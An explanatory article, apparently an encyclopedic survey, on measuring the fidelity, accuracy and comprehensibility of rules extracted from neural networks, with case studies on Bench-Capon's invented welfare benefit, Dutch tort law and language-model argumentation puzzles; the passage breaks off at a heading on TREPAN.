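# Judging Rules and Decision Structures Extracted from a Model: Measures and Case Studies

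## What is extracted from a model, and how its quality is measured

Rule extraction turns a trained machine-learning model into something people can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. A neural network holds what it has learned in a large number of numerical weights, from which nobody can directly read a decision policy. A short list of rules gives an auditor or a doctor something to check and dispute, provided it describes the network correctly. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the idea to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant published a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on such methods and found many from the 1990s, then a lull, and renewed interest in recent years.

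The *source model* is the trained model, and the *extracted structure* is what researchers draw out of it to describe how it decides. This structure may be a set of rules, a tree, a state machine or a circuit. A state machine is a set of states, with arrows showing which input leads from one to the next. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with one task. They test it by *ablation*, replacing a component's output with a neutral or unrelated value to see what changes. Some tasks also have a *reference rule* that defines the right answers, as a tax schedule does for a model that computes tax. A model that predicts which patients will relapse has no reference rule, only a record of which patients did.

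Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, describe a simple extraction method. The method first trains a network on labelled data and records the network's outputs on the same inputs. It then trains a decision tree on those inputs, using the network's outputs in place of the original labels. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is an if-then rule, with the tests along the path as its conditions. A simple model fitted in this way to imitate another model's outputs is a *surrogate*. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call such methods pedagogical, because they treat the network as a closed box. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Eclectic methods also look inside the network, but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

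### One task, three comparisons

In an invented example, a courier adds a surcharge to any parcel that weighs more than 20 kg or measures more than 120 cm. This tariff is the reference rule. A model trained on old invoices has learned it imperfectly and adds the surcharge above 18 kg or above 150 cm. A researcher then extracts a structure from the model, consisting of a single rule that adds the surcharge if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg.

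| Parcel | Reference rule | Source model | Extracted structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kg, 80 cm | surcharge | surcharge | surcharge |
| 10 kg, 130 cm | surcharge | no surcharge | no surcharge |
| 10 kg, 160 cm | surcharge | surcharge | no surcharge |
| 19 kg, 100 cm | no surcharge | surcharge | no surcharge |
| 5 kg, 40 cm | no surcharge | no surcharge | no surcharge |

The model agrees with the tariff on three of the five parcels, and the extracted rule agrees with the model on three and with the tariff on three. All three scores are 60%, but each comes from a different set of parcels. For the 130 cm parcel, the model's decision is wrong and the extracted rule describes it correctly. For the 19 kg parcel, the rule gives the right charge but misdescribes the model, so a check against the tariff alone would count this parcel in the rule's favour.

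An explanation that looks sensible does not necessarily describe the model correctly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations of AI models, point out that an odd-looking explanation may come from a faulty explanation method or from a flawed model, and that inspection alone cannot show which. The most popular kind of metric in their catalogue, with 119 references, compares explanations with a "ground truth" from annotated or synthetic data. They warn that when people have written the annotations, the metric tends to measure agreement with human expectations, so an accurate explanation of a model that reasons badly scores low. A *planted rule* is a more reliable reference: researchers train a known rule into a model and check extraction methods against it. They still have to compare the model with the rule to confirm that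 the model learned it.

On a yes-or-no question, the three comparisons constrain one another. The model's answer, the structure's answer and the correct answer cannot all differ, so either all three agree or exactly one differs from the other two. Suppose the model and the structure are each right on 90% of cases. They agree with each other on 80% of cases if they never err on the same case, and on 100% if they always err together. The two accuracy figures therefore only loosely limit how well the structure describes the model. When both are right on 99% of cases, they agree on between 98% and 100%. Such high agreement is weak evidence that the structure describes the model, because an equally accurate rule that someone worked out from the task, without looking at the model, would reach it too.

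The source model's mistakes are more informative in that situation. *Error agreement* is the share of the source model's wrong answers that the extracted structure reproduces exactly. The courier's model errs on the 130 cm parcel and the 19 kg parcel, and the extracted rule reproduces only the error on the 130 cm parcel, so error agreement is 50%. When a task has more than two possible answers, a different wrong answer from the extracted structure does not count as agreement.

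### The four criteria

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), proposed a taxonomy of extraction methods that judges the quality of rules by accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou, writing nine years later, called this the prevailing framework in the field, and gave formulas for accuracy and fidelity. Write *h*(x) for the answer of the reference rule on input x, *m*(x) for that of the source model and *s*(x) for that of the extracted structure, with x ranging over a test set X. Then:

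accuracy of the structure = 1 − Prob{*s*(x) ≠ *h*(x)}

fidelity of the structure = 1 − Prob{*s*(x) ≠ *m*(x)}

*Accuracy* is the share of test cases on which the structure gives the right answer. The source model's accuracy is defined the same way, with *m* in place of *s*. *Fidelity* is the share of test cases on which the structure gives the same answer as the source model, whether or not that answer is right. Where no reference rule exists, recorded outcomes are used in place of *h*.

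Both figures depend on the test set as much as on the structure. If only one parcel in a thousand is longer than 120 cm, an extracted rule that omits length will score almost as well as one that includes it. Researchers can address this with a *dedicated test set*, in which one condition of the reference rule alone decides the answer. In this example, the set could contain light parcels of varying length. Whether the test cases are fresh also matters. Dembinsky and colleagues note that methods for building surrogates often optimise the same metric later used to evaluate them, so a good score may reflect the optimisation more than the quality of the explanation.

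*Consistency* concerns repetition. Train the model several times, extract a structure each time, and ask how often all the structures agree. For K training sessions Schaaf and colleagues write it as:

consistency = Prob{*s*₁(x) = *s*₂(x) = … = *s*ₖ(x)}, where k = K

A low value is hard to interpret because the extraction method may be unstable, or the training sessions may have produced models that decide differently, in which case faithful structures should also differ. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require explanations of different models to be similar, since models can reach the same predictions by different reasoning. They use "consistency" more narrowly, to mean that a method gives the same explanation whenever it is applied to the same model and input.

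*Comprehensibility* has no single formula, so researchers usually count the rules and the conditions per rule. For trees, Schaaf and colleagues use the average path length, which is the average number of tests an input passes through before it gets an answer. If the courier's tariff is drawn as a tree that tests weight first, and length only for parcels of 20 kg or less, the five parcels need 1.8 tests on average, while the extracted rule needs one. Moradi and Samwald, in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), add the length of the longest rule and the number of pairs of rules that share a condition. All of these measure size, which is only a stand-in for ease of understanding. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* cites Freitas's caution that fewer rules are not necessarily easier to understand.

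Papers use terms for rule quality differently, so a reader has to check what each one measured. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "fidelity" often means agreement with the training data, though one would expect it to mean agreement with the network. The paper uses "consistency" in the logical sense that some network could obey all the rules at once. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover.

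Zhou points out that accuracy and fidelity can also conflict. When the network is wrong about a new test case, the rules must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Several researchers had found extracted rules that generalised better than the networks they came from, and Zhou notes that pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. Zhou recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is a readable and accurate predictor and the network is only a means of getting one. When the goal is to understand the network, Zhou recommends ignoring accuracy and being suspicious of rules that outperform the network, because they cannot show how it actually works.

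The argument is sound about the choice of goal, but accuracy still has one diagnostic use for someone with the second aim. If a structure is right on 95% of cases and its source model is right on 90%, the two must disagree on at least 5% of cases, and those disagreements are a good place to start investigating.

### Agreement in answers and agreement in reasons

Fidelity, as defined so far, compares only answers. Suppose that in one warehouse every parcel above 18 kg is longer than 100 cm, and every lighter parcel is shorter. A model that tests weight and a structure that tests length will agree on every parcel in the records, so fidelity is 100% even though the structure tests the wrong feature. A heavy but short parcel would reveal the mistake, because the model and the structure would give different answers.

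Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call agreement in answers *external fidelity* and stress that it does not guarantee *internal fidelity*. Internal fidelity is the degree to which the structure reaches its answers by the same steps or evidence as the source model, and it is much harder to measure. One general method ranks the input features by their importance to the model and by their importance to the structure, then compares the two rankings with a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

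This works for any kind of model, but it is coarse. Two models may both rank weight above length and still have different weight limits, or even differ in whether extra weight makes a surcharge more or less likely.

Extracted rules can be compared more directly with a source model that already consists of rules. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees that vote. For rule lists extracted from forests, Bonasera and Carrizosa propose measuring the percentage of trees that have at least one complete path in the list and the percentage that have at least one condition in it. Suppose a tree contains the path "feature 10 is at most 0.7 and feature 8 is at most 12.2". A list that includes this whole path represents the tree on both measures. If the list's only related rule is "feature 10 is at most 0.7 and feature 5 is at most −4.1", it shares one condition with the tree and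 represents it only on the looser measure. Even the stricter measure is lenient, because a tree counts as represented when just one of its many paths is in the list.

A neural network has no ready-made paths to compare with a surrogate's, so studies of internal fidelity have to examine or alter the network's components. This may partly explain why so few papers measure it. In Dembinsky and colleagues' catalogue, 34 references propose ways to compare a surrogate's outputs with the source model's, and three propose ways to compare their internal workings.

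### Whole models and single neighbourhoods

Researchers call a structure global if it is meant to describe the model on every input, and local if it is meant to describe the model only near one input. For a parcel of 10 kg and 155 cm, the rule "surcharge if longer than 150 cm" is an excellent local account of the courier's model, because it matches the model's answer on every parcel of 18 kg or less. It would be a poor global account because it leaves out weight.

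Fidelity has to be measured on the cases that the claim covers. In the online catalogue that accompanies *Unifying VXAI*, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes local fidelity as agreement within a neighbourhood of the chosen input, which may consist of real or synthetic cases. The result depends on the size of that neighbourhood. If it is wide enough to include short parcels of 25 kg, the same local rule starts to fail. A local score is therefore difficult to interpret without a description of the neighbourhood, and a high score does not justify applying the rule outside it.

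### A rule with 95% fidelity that describes almost nothing

In another invented example, a model receives 1,000 applications, refuses 950 and grants 50. The rule "always refuse", offered as an explanation of how the model decides, agrees with it on 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. The rule is also as short as possible, and if extraction yields the same rule each time the model is retrained, its consistency is perfect. Yet it reproduces none of the 50 grants, so it does not explain how the model distinguishes the applications it grants from those it refuses.

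"Always refuse" is the *majority baseline* here, the structure that gives the source model's most common answer to every input. Its fidelity equals the share of inputs that get that answer from the source model, and it should be reported beside any other fidelity score. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparison with naive or random baselines in general, because few metrics have a threshold for a good score. They also recommend comparing a surrogate with a simple model trained directly on the data, to see whether going through the source model was worthwhile.

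Cohen's kappa builds a correction for chance into the score. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated but kept their proportions, the formula is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The model refuses with frequency 0.95 and the rule with frequency 1, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on refusals and 0.05 × 0 = 0 on grants. Their sum, *p*ₑ = 0.95, equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

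A second rule list grants 80 applications, 40 of which the model also grants. It misses 10 of the model's grants and adds 40 that the model refused, so it also disagrees with the model on 50 cases.

| Measure | "Always refuse" | Second rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, all cases | 95% | 95% |
| Fidelity on the model's 950 refusals | 100% | 95.8% |
| Fidelity on the model's 50 grants | 0% | 80% |
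| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The rows for refusals and grants show *stratified fidelity*, which is fidelity reported separately for chosen kinds of case. Moradi and Samwald define it for one class of answer at a time, as the share of inputs receiving that answer from the source model that also receive it from the structure. Overall fidelity is the average of these figures weighted by the number of cases in each class, so a class of 50 among 1,000 has little effect on it. Stratified fidelity can still make a structure look better than it is. The second rule list reproduces 80% of the model's grants, but the model grants only half of the applications that the list grants (40 of 80), so both figures need reporting.

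The choice of strata depends on the question. The DFKI catalogue notes that researchers form classes either from the source model's answers or from the true labels, and using the true labels brings the model's mistakes into each class. Strata may also be groups of people, or the cases on which the source model errs. For those cases, stratified fidelity equals error agreement. Each stratum has its own majority baseline. If a model refuses 99% of applicants from one town and 70% from another, the rule "always refuse" has a fidelity of 99% for the first town and 70% for the second. A gap in fidelity between two groups can therefore come from the model's refusal rates alone.

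### Inspecting a single case

An average does not show where a structure goes wrong, so an evaluator has to look at individual inputs. The evaluator first follows the structure's path for an input, noting each condition and the final answer, and checks that answer against the source model's. The next step is to change one feature that the path tests, by enough to send the input down a different branch, and record the structure's new answer before running the model. The evaluator then runs the model on the changed input and compares the predicted change with the actual one. The 25 kg parcel passes the first check because the extracted rule and the courier's model both add the surcharge. When the weight is reduced to 19 kg, the rule predicts no surcharge, but the model still adds it. The evaluator should also try changing a feature that the path ignores. When the length of the 5 kg parcel is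 increased from 40 cm to 160 cm, the rule predicts no change, but the model adds a surcharge.

Such a test can mislead if the changed input is a combination that never occurs in practice, because a mismatch there is weak evidence about ordinary cases. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a feature may also have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the input, so that removing it leaves the model's output unchanged even though the model uses it. They also warn that authors who show a handful of examples may pick favourable ones. Choosing the cases by a fixed method, such as a random draw or a full list of the model's errors, guards against that.

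Moradi and Samwald give an example from a neural network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. One question asks which singer had "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain" as a theme song. The right class is a person, but the network chose the class for mountains. The extracted structure, which scores words by how strongly they go with each class and picks the class with the highest total, made the same error. The word "mountain" gave that class a score of 0.666, against 0.661 for a date, which the word "when" suggested. This is a believable reason for the error, and it can be tested by removing "mountain" from the question. Only "when" then remains of the evidence printed for this case, so the structure's answer changes to a date. If the network's answer also changes to a date, the explanation has passed the test. If the network still chooses mountains, something other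 than that word was enough to produce the error.

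## A welfare benefit rule that networks only partly learned

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, invented a welfare benefit to find out whether a neural network that decides cases correctly also applies the right rule. The benefit covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, preferred an invented benefit to a real one because nobody can check a network's reasoning in a field of law that nobody fully understands. An applicant has to meet all six of these conditions:

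1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

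Twelve features describe each applicant: age, gender, the five contribution years, marriage, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant "noise" features to see whether they would hurt performance. Conditions 1 and 6 are awkward because gender matters only for people aged 60 to 64, and the effect of distance reverses with the patient type, so neither distance nor patient type is informative alone.

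In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) repeated the experiment with current software. Like Bench-Capon, they trained small networks with one, two or three hidden layers (the layers of computing units between the inputs and the output). They repeated the process 50 times, with new data each time, and averaged the scores. They also ran it with 50,000 training cases instead of the original 2,400, in case the first networks had been trained on too little data.

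### Why four conditions were almost enough

Bench-Capon's networks classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of new cases correctly. Bench-Capon then plotted their output for applicants who met every condition except possibly one. When only distance and patient type varied, the output of all three networks stayed close to 1, meaning eligible. When only age and gender varied, two of the networks approved even very young applicants. The network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, did take age and gender into account, but its age limit was far too low and differed by 15 years between women and men instead of five.

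The explanation lies in how the refused cases were built. Half of the cases were eligible, and the refused half consisted of six equal groups. Each group was built to fail one particular condition, with random values for every feature outside that condition. Steging and colleagues call this *type A* data. The random values usually break other conditions too, so a refused case fails 4.1 conditions on average. A network that misses one failure can still refuse the applicant because of another.

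Bench-Capon calculated how accurate a network could be if it ignored the age and distance conditions and checked only conditions 2 to 5. The calculation uses 1,200 refused cases, 200 for each condition, and assumes that random values fail any given condition half the time. The network rejects all 800 cases built to fail one of the four conditions it checks. Each of the other 400, which fail on age or distance, has a one in sixteen chance of meeting all four, so the network wrongly approves 25 of them. It also approves all 1,200 eligible applicants, so it makes 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy that Bench-Capon gives as 98.95%.

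The one-half figure is a simplification. In the replication, capital ranges from £0 to £10,000, so a random value fails that condition 70% of the time, and random contributions fail theirs 81% of the time. At those rates, only about six of the 400 cases would get through, and four conditions would be enough to reach nearly 99.8% accuracy.

The same calculation shows how little a network can learn about distance from type A data. A training set of 2,400 cases contains 200 refusals built to fail on distance, but on average only about one of them meets the other five conditions. A network that checks those five and ignores distance will therefore get roughly one training case wrong. With 50,000 cases the number rises to about 22, still a tiny share of the training set.

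In *type B* data, each refused case fails exactly one condition, while eligible cases are generated as before. Now 200 of the 2,400 training cases fail only the distance condition, and a rule that checks only conditions 2 to 5 would score just 83.3%, because it would approve every applicant who fails on age or distance.

Researchers disagree about which type of data is more realistic. Bench-Capon thought that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so refused claims would tend to fail one or two conditions, and narrowly, as in type B. Bench-Capon admitted that this assumes claimants know something about the rules. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, a paper from the 2021 JURIX conference on legal information systems, Steging, Renooij and Verheij call type A more realistic because its makers control so little of the distribution. Neither side offers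 figures on real claimants. Bench-Capon's argument seems stronger for a benefit that requires an application, since random values produce people, such as unmarried ten-year-olds, who would hardly ever apply.

### Building a test for one condition

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's plots into scores by building dedicated test sets. For the distance condition the procedure is as follows:

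1. Give every case values that meet the other five conditions.
2. Run patient type and distance through their full range of values, in every combination.
3. Label each case with the reference rule. Since nothing else can cause a refusal, distance and patient type alone decide the label.
4. Run the network on these cases and compare its answers with the labels.

Distances go up in steps of five miles, which makes 40 combinations with the two patient types. Each combination occurs 1,000 times with different values for the remaining features, giving 40,000 cases, half of which are eligible. The age and gender set has the same design, and 42.5% of its cases are eligible.

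Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component at a time on inputs with known answers. In their general method, the evaluator first measures the model's ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is high enough. Someone who knows the field then designs test sets for chosen parts of the rule. Finally, the evaluator runs the model on those sets and looks at its individual outputs as well as its score.

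The networks with one hidden layer scored as follows:

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age and gender test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, type A | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 cases, type B | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 cases, type A | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 cases, type B | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

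The first row is the central result. On the distance test, a network that always gives the same answer would score 50%, and the trained networks scored 50.05%. On the age and gender test, refusing everyone would score 57.5%, which is more than the networks scored. With about twenty times as many type A cases, the networks came within 0.2 points of a perfect score on ordinary cases but still misjudged more than a third of the cases on both dedicated tests.

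Changing the kind of training data had a much larger effect. After training on 2,400 type B cases, the networks scored over 30 points higher on both dedicated tests but about three points lower on type A cases. With 50,000 type B cases, that drop almost disappeared. Bench-Capon had also retrained networks on cases with a single failure and found a large improvement, though the networks' age limits were still 15 years too low. The network with three hidden layers never learned that data properly.

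These results also show that the networks were complex enough to represent the two conditions. In a further experiment, Steging and colleagues based the benefit on age and distance alone and removed the noise features. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 type A cases of this simpler benefit, scored 99.68% on the age test and 97.75% on the distance test.

Even a dedicated test set can fail to reveal an error. Because ages go up in steps of five, gender affects the right answer only at age 60, where a woman qualifies and a man does not. A network that applied an age limit of 60 to everyone would be wrong only about men of exactly 60, who make up one fortieth of the set, so it would score 97.5%. After training on 50,000 type B cases, the networks with three hidden layers scored 96.72%, which is not enough to establish whether they had learned the different age limits for men and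 women. But the plots show that their average output switches from refusal to approval at 60 for women and at 65 for men.

### The legal rule as a description of the network

Suppose the structure extracted from one of the networks in the table's first row is the legal rule itself, with all six conditions correct. Its accuracy is 100% by definition. Its fidelity equals the network's accuracy, because both compare the network's answers with the rule's. The first row therefore also gives the full rule's fidelity, which is 98.97% on type A cases and about 50% on the distance cases.

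So a researcher who tested this structure only on type A cases would report near-perfect fidelity for a rule even though one of its conditions has almost no effect on the network's decisions. This mistake would be tempting because the rule also matches the law.

On type A data the networks got 1.03% of cases wrong, so they can have refused only a few eligible applicants. The eligible half of the type B set is generated in the same way, so the networks must have been right about nearly all of it too. To score 72.39% on the whole type B set, they can have refused only 45% to 47% of the applicants who failed a single condition, all of whom the legal rule refuses.

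One obvious shorter rule for describing these networks keeps conditions 2 to 5 and drops age and distance. On the distance test, this rule approves everyone. If the replicated networks did nearly the same, as Bench-Capon's did and as the score of 50.05% suggests, the rule's fidelity there is close to 100%, although it is wrong about the law. On type B data, however, it refuses two thirds of the applicants with a single failure, while the networks refused 45% to 47%. It therefore misdescribes the networks on at least about a fifth of those applicants. The networks only partly learned even the four conditions that the rule keeps, since they approved many applicants who failed only one of them.

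The choice of data matters for building a structure as well as for testing it. A surrogate fitted to a network's answers on type A cases gains almost nothing from correctly describing how the network treats distance, for the same reason that the network gained almost nothing from learning the distance condition. A researcher can avoid this by adding cases that fail only one condition to the data used for extraction.

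Other learning programs have had trouble with the benefit, though not always with the same conditions. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe several attempts to learn rules from the data. HeRo produced accurate rules that leave out contributions. Another program had particular difficulty with distance, even after the noise features were removed and ages were grouped into the legally relevant bands. A third let an expert explain why it had misclassified certain cases. It needed six explanations to produce very accurate rules, and their distance limit was still slightly wrong.

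None of these rule sets came from a neural network, so their accuracy is no evidence of fidelity to one. HeRo's rules and Bench-Capon's networks both did well on ordinary cases, but if a network had learned the contributions condition, it and HeRo's rules would give different results for an applicant whose only problem was unpaid contributions.

### One applicant, step by step

The JURIX paper gives the full details of a single applicant. She is 84 years old, has paid contributions in four of the last five years, is married to the patient and is not absent from the UK. She has £1,569 in capital. The patient is an out-patient, and she lives 74 miles from the hospital.

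At 84, she is above the age threshold of 60, and her four paid years are just enough for the second condition. She also meets the conditions on marriage, absence and capital. For an out-patient the distance must be at least 50 miles, and hers is 74, so the legal rule grants the benefit. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 type A cases, also approved her.

Her approval is poor evidence that the network applies the distance condition, because a network that ignored distance would also have approved her. The next table compares the legal rule with the shorter rule that checks only conditions 2 to 5, using altered versions of her details.

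| Change to the applicant | Legal rule | Conditions 2 to 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | grant | grant |
| The patient is an in-patient | refuse | grant |
| The patient is an in-patient 30 miles away | grant | grant |
| She is 50 years old | refuse | grant |
| She missed a second year of contributions | refuse | refuse |

The second row is the useful test for distance because only the patient type has changed, which makes 74 miles too far. Steging and colleagues published explanations only for the original applicant, but their average scores give some idea of how the networks would judge this one. Networks trained on 2,400 type A cases appear to approve nearly everyone in the distance set, so they would very probably approve her. The networks trained on 50,000 cases scored 64.44% on that set. Half the set is eligible, and these networks refuse hardly any eligible applicants, so they must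 have approved about 71% of the people who failed on distance.

That 71% is an average over many distances. A network may handle someone 24 miles beyond the limit better than someone right at it, so the only way to find out how it handles this applicant is to run it on her changed details.

### Important features, wrongly used

Bench-Capon had already tried to extract rules from a network by training one in reverse. The decision became the input, the applicant's features became the outputs, and any output far from 0.5 marked a feature that mattered. Marriage came out at 0.995 and absence at 0.016, which is correct, since absence counts against an applicant. Two noise features ranked above gender. Distance and patient type stayed near the middle, at 0.56 and 0.409. Eligible applicants can have any distance and either patient type in the right combination, so examining features one at a time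 doesn't reveal that either one matters. Bench-Capon concluded that rules with such combinations are hard to discover without some idea of what to look for.

In the JURIX paper, Steging and colleagues tried two much newer methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes altered copies of one input, records the network's answers and fits a simple linear model to them as a local surrogate. SHAP divides the network's output for one input among the features, using a scheme from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The researchers averaged SHAP values over 500 type A cases to rank the features for the whole network. They also checked 120 individual LIME explanations, none of which contradicted the SHAP results.

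For the 84-year-old applicant, both methods gave most of the relevant features high importance. Her one unpaid year counted against her, as it should. Gender had little weight, which is reasonable at her age, but so did patient type and distance.

Over the 500 cases, SHAP exposed the faults of the networks trained on 2,400 type A cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and distance ranked no higher than some of the noise features. An auditor who knew the law would have noticed the problem. For the networks trained on 50,000 type A cases, however, SHAP gave high importance to patient type and distance. Only gender scored low, and it matters for few applicants. The ranking looked right, even though these networks scored only 64.44% on the distance test.

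High importance does not show at what distance the decision changes, or in which direction for each patient type. For example, suppose a network refused visitors of in-patients only beyond 80 miles, and visitors of out-patients only below 20 miles. Distance and patient type would both count as important because the network depends on both, but it would score 67.5% on the distance test, not far from what the real networks achieved.

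The choice of cases probably made matters worse. A set of 500 type A cases contains, on average, about 0.2 applicants whom the law refuses because of distance alone. The SHAP averages therefore come almost entirely from cases where the network's treatment of distance cannot change whether its answer is right.

Steging and colleagues conclude that these methods can expose a faulty rule but cannot guarantee a sound one. A list of important features is a much weaker claim than an extracted rule. An extracted rule predicts what the network will decide when an applicant's patient changes from out-patient to in-patient, and running the network on that case can show the prediction to be wrong. A list of features makes no such prediction.

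### Dutch tort law

The benefit is fictional, and its conditions are independent of one another. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), a shorter paper with the same main title as the replication, applied the method to a real law. Two articles of the Dutch civil code set out when a person has to repair damage done to someone else. There must be damage, and the person's act must have caused it, be unlawful, and be imputable to the person through fault, law or common opinion. If the act broke a statutory duty, the duty must also be meant to protect against this kind of damage.

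Ten yes-or-no features describe a case, which makes 1,024 possible cases. In 112 of them there is a duty to repair. One dedicated test set varies only the features that decide unlawfulness and has 168 cases. Another varies only the features that decide imputability and has 128. (The paper's formulas attach these two names the wrong way round, but the text of the law and the sizes of the sets show which is which.)

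Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover the whole law, scored between 99.5% and 100% on every test. The researchers also trained networks on only 500 cases:

| Hidden layers | Balanced test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness test | Imputability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| Two | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| Three | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |

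The networks with three hidden layers scored 91.45% on imputability, only about four points more than they would have scored by always answering "duty". That constant answer scores 87.5%, because there is a duty to repair in 112 of the 128 cases. If the networks got those 112 right, they correctly rejected only about five of the 16 cases in which the act was not imputable.

The make-up of the training set suggests where those five came from. According to the paper, the 500 training cases cover 35.35% of the possible ones, or 362. That is the number to expect if training included all 112 cases with a duty and 250 of the 912 without one. On average, between four and five of the 16 non-imputable cases would then have been in the training set, and the networks may have done little more than memorize those. They did better on unlawfulness. Only about 15 of the 56 lawful acts would have appeared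 in training, but the networks correctly rejected about 44.

Steging and colleagues also conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability, but they rely on a table of average outputs that is inconsistent with their accuracy scores. The table gives the networks with three hidden layers an average output of 0.875 for non-imputable cases, which they read as an error rate of 87.5%. That rate would give an accuracy of 89.1% on the imputability test, not 91.45%. The table also gives an average output of 0.018 for lawful acts, which is far too low for networks that misclassified about a fifth of them. The accuracy scores support a milder version of the conclusion, since they imply that the networks misclassified roughly two thirds of the non-imputable cases.

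As with the benefit, an extracted rule that matched the text of the law would have a fidelity to these networks of 98.23% on the balanced test but only about 32% on the 16 cases that fail on imputability alone.

### When nobody knows the rule

All of these tests depend on a known rule. Bench-Capon stressed that without one, nobody could have told that the conditions the networks had learned were incomplete. Steging and colleagues also give no general procedure for constructing the test sets, and they need experts to choose which parts of the rule to test. A test for distance, for example, cannot detect that a network relies on one of the noise features. In *Responsible AI*, the slides for a talk, Steging (2022) recommended testing "what you do know" in fields without a known structure.

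An evaluator can check each condition in an extracted structure without knowing the law, by building a dedicated test set for that condition and comparing the structure's answers with the network's. Conditions that the structure leaves out are harder to catch, because with 52 noise features there are too many combinations to test them all.

Later work by the same group moved closer to real legal data but kept a known rule. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used a model, built with help from legal experts, of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The model uses 32 yes-or-no facts to decide five issues, all of which must hold for a verdict of violation. The researchers generated artificial cases from this model because experts would have had to annotate real judgments by hand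 to extract the facts.

The paper measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like Cohen's kappa, accounts for unbalanced answers. It uses a scale on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on ordinary cases but 93.09 on the dedicated test for the third issue and 94.94 on the test for the fifth, the two most complex issues. The paper adds a fourth step to the method, retraining the network on data tailored to its weaknesses. Here that meant cases without a violation in which only one issue fails, as in type B data. The two scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and tailored data helped most when there was little training data.

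Retraining produces a new source model, so a structure extracted before retraining needs to be tested again. A rule that correctly left out the distance condition for a network trained on type A data would describe the same network badly after it was retrained on type B data.

The group has since turned to language models. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) presents generated puzzles in which a witness is to be believed unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. In one example, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement defeats Charlie's, but nobody contradicts Bob, so Alice should not be believed. GPT-4o discussed the statements in order, failed to account for Bob's and answered that the train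 was late. It answered correctly when the researchers reordered the statements as Dan, Charlie, Bob, Alice.

The tests covered seven models from 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken. The strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved all 75 puzzles in which the accusations form a single chain. It scored 91.6% on 262 branching puzzles chosen because GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed them.

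On the full set of 2,540 branching puzzles, the right answer is "no" more than 91% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.77%. It was right on about 95% of the puzzles whose answer is "yes" and about 48% of the others, which led the researchers to suspect that it tends to accept the first statement it reads. If so, shuffling the statements should make it say "yes" less often, because the first statement in the original puzzles is always the claim in question. After shuffling, GPT-4o got about 76% of the "yes" puzzles and about 75% of the "no" puzzles right, which is consistent with the hypothesis being at least partly true.

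## Decision trees and rule lists extracted from small neural networks

Most extraction methods are meant for networks where nobody knows the rule, unlike with the welfare benefit. An evaluator then has to choose which inputs to use when comparing the network with the extracted structure. Evaluators usually use a sample of real cases, but they can also add artificial cases or, if the network is small enough, cover every possible input.

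### How TREPAN grows a tree

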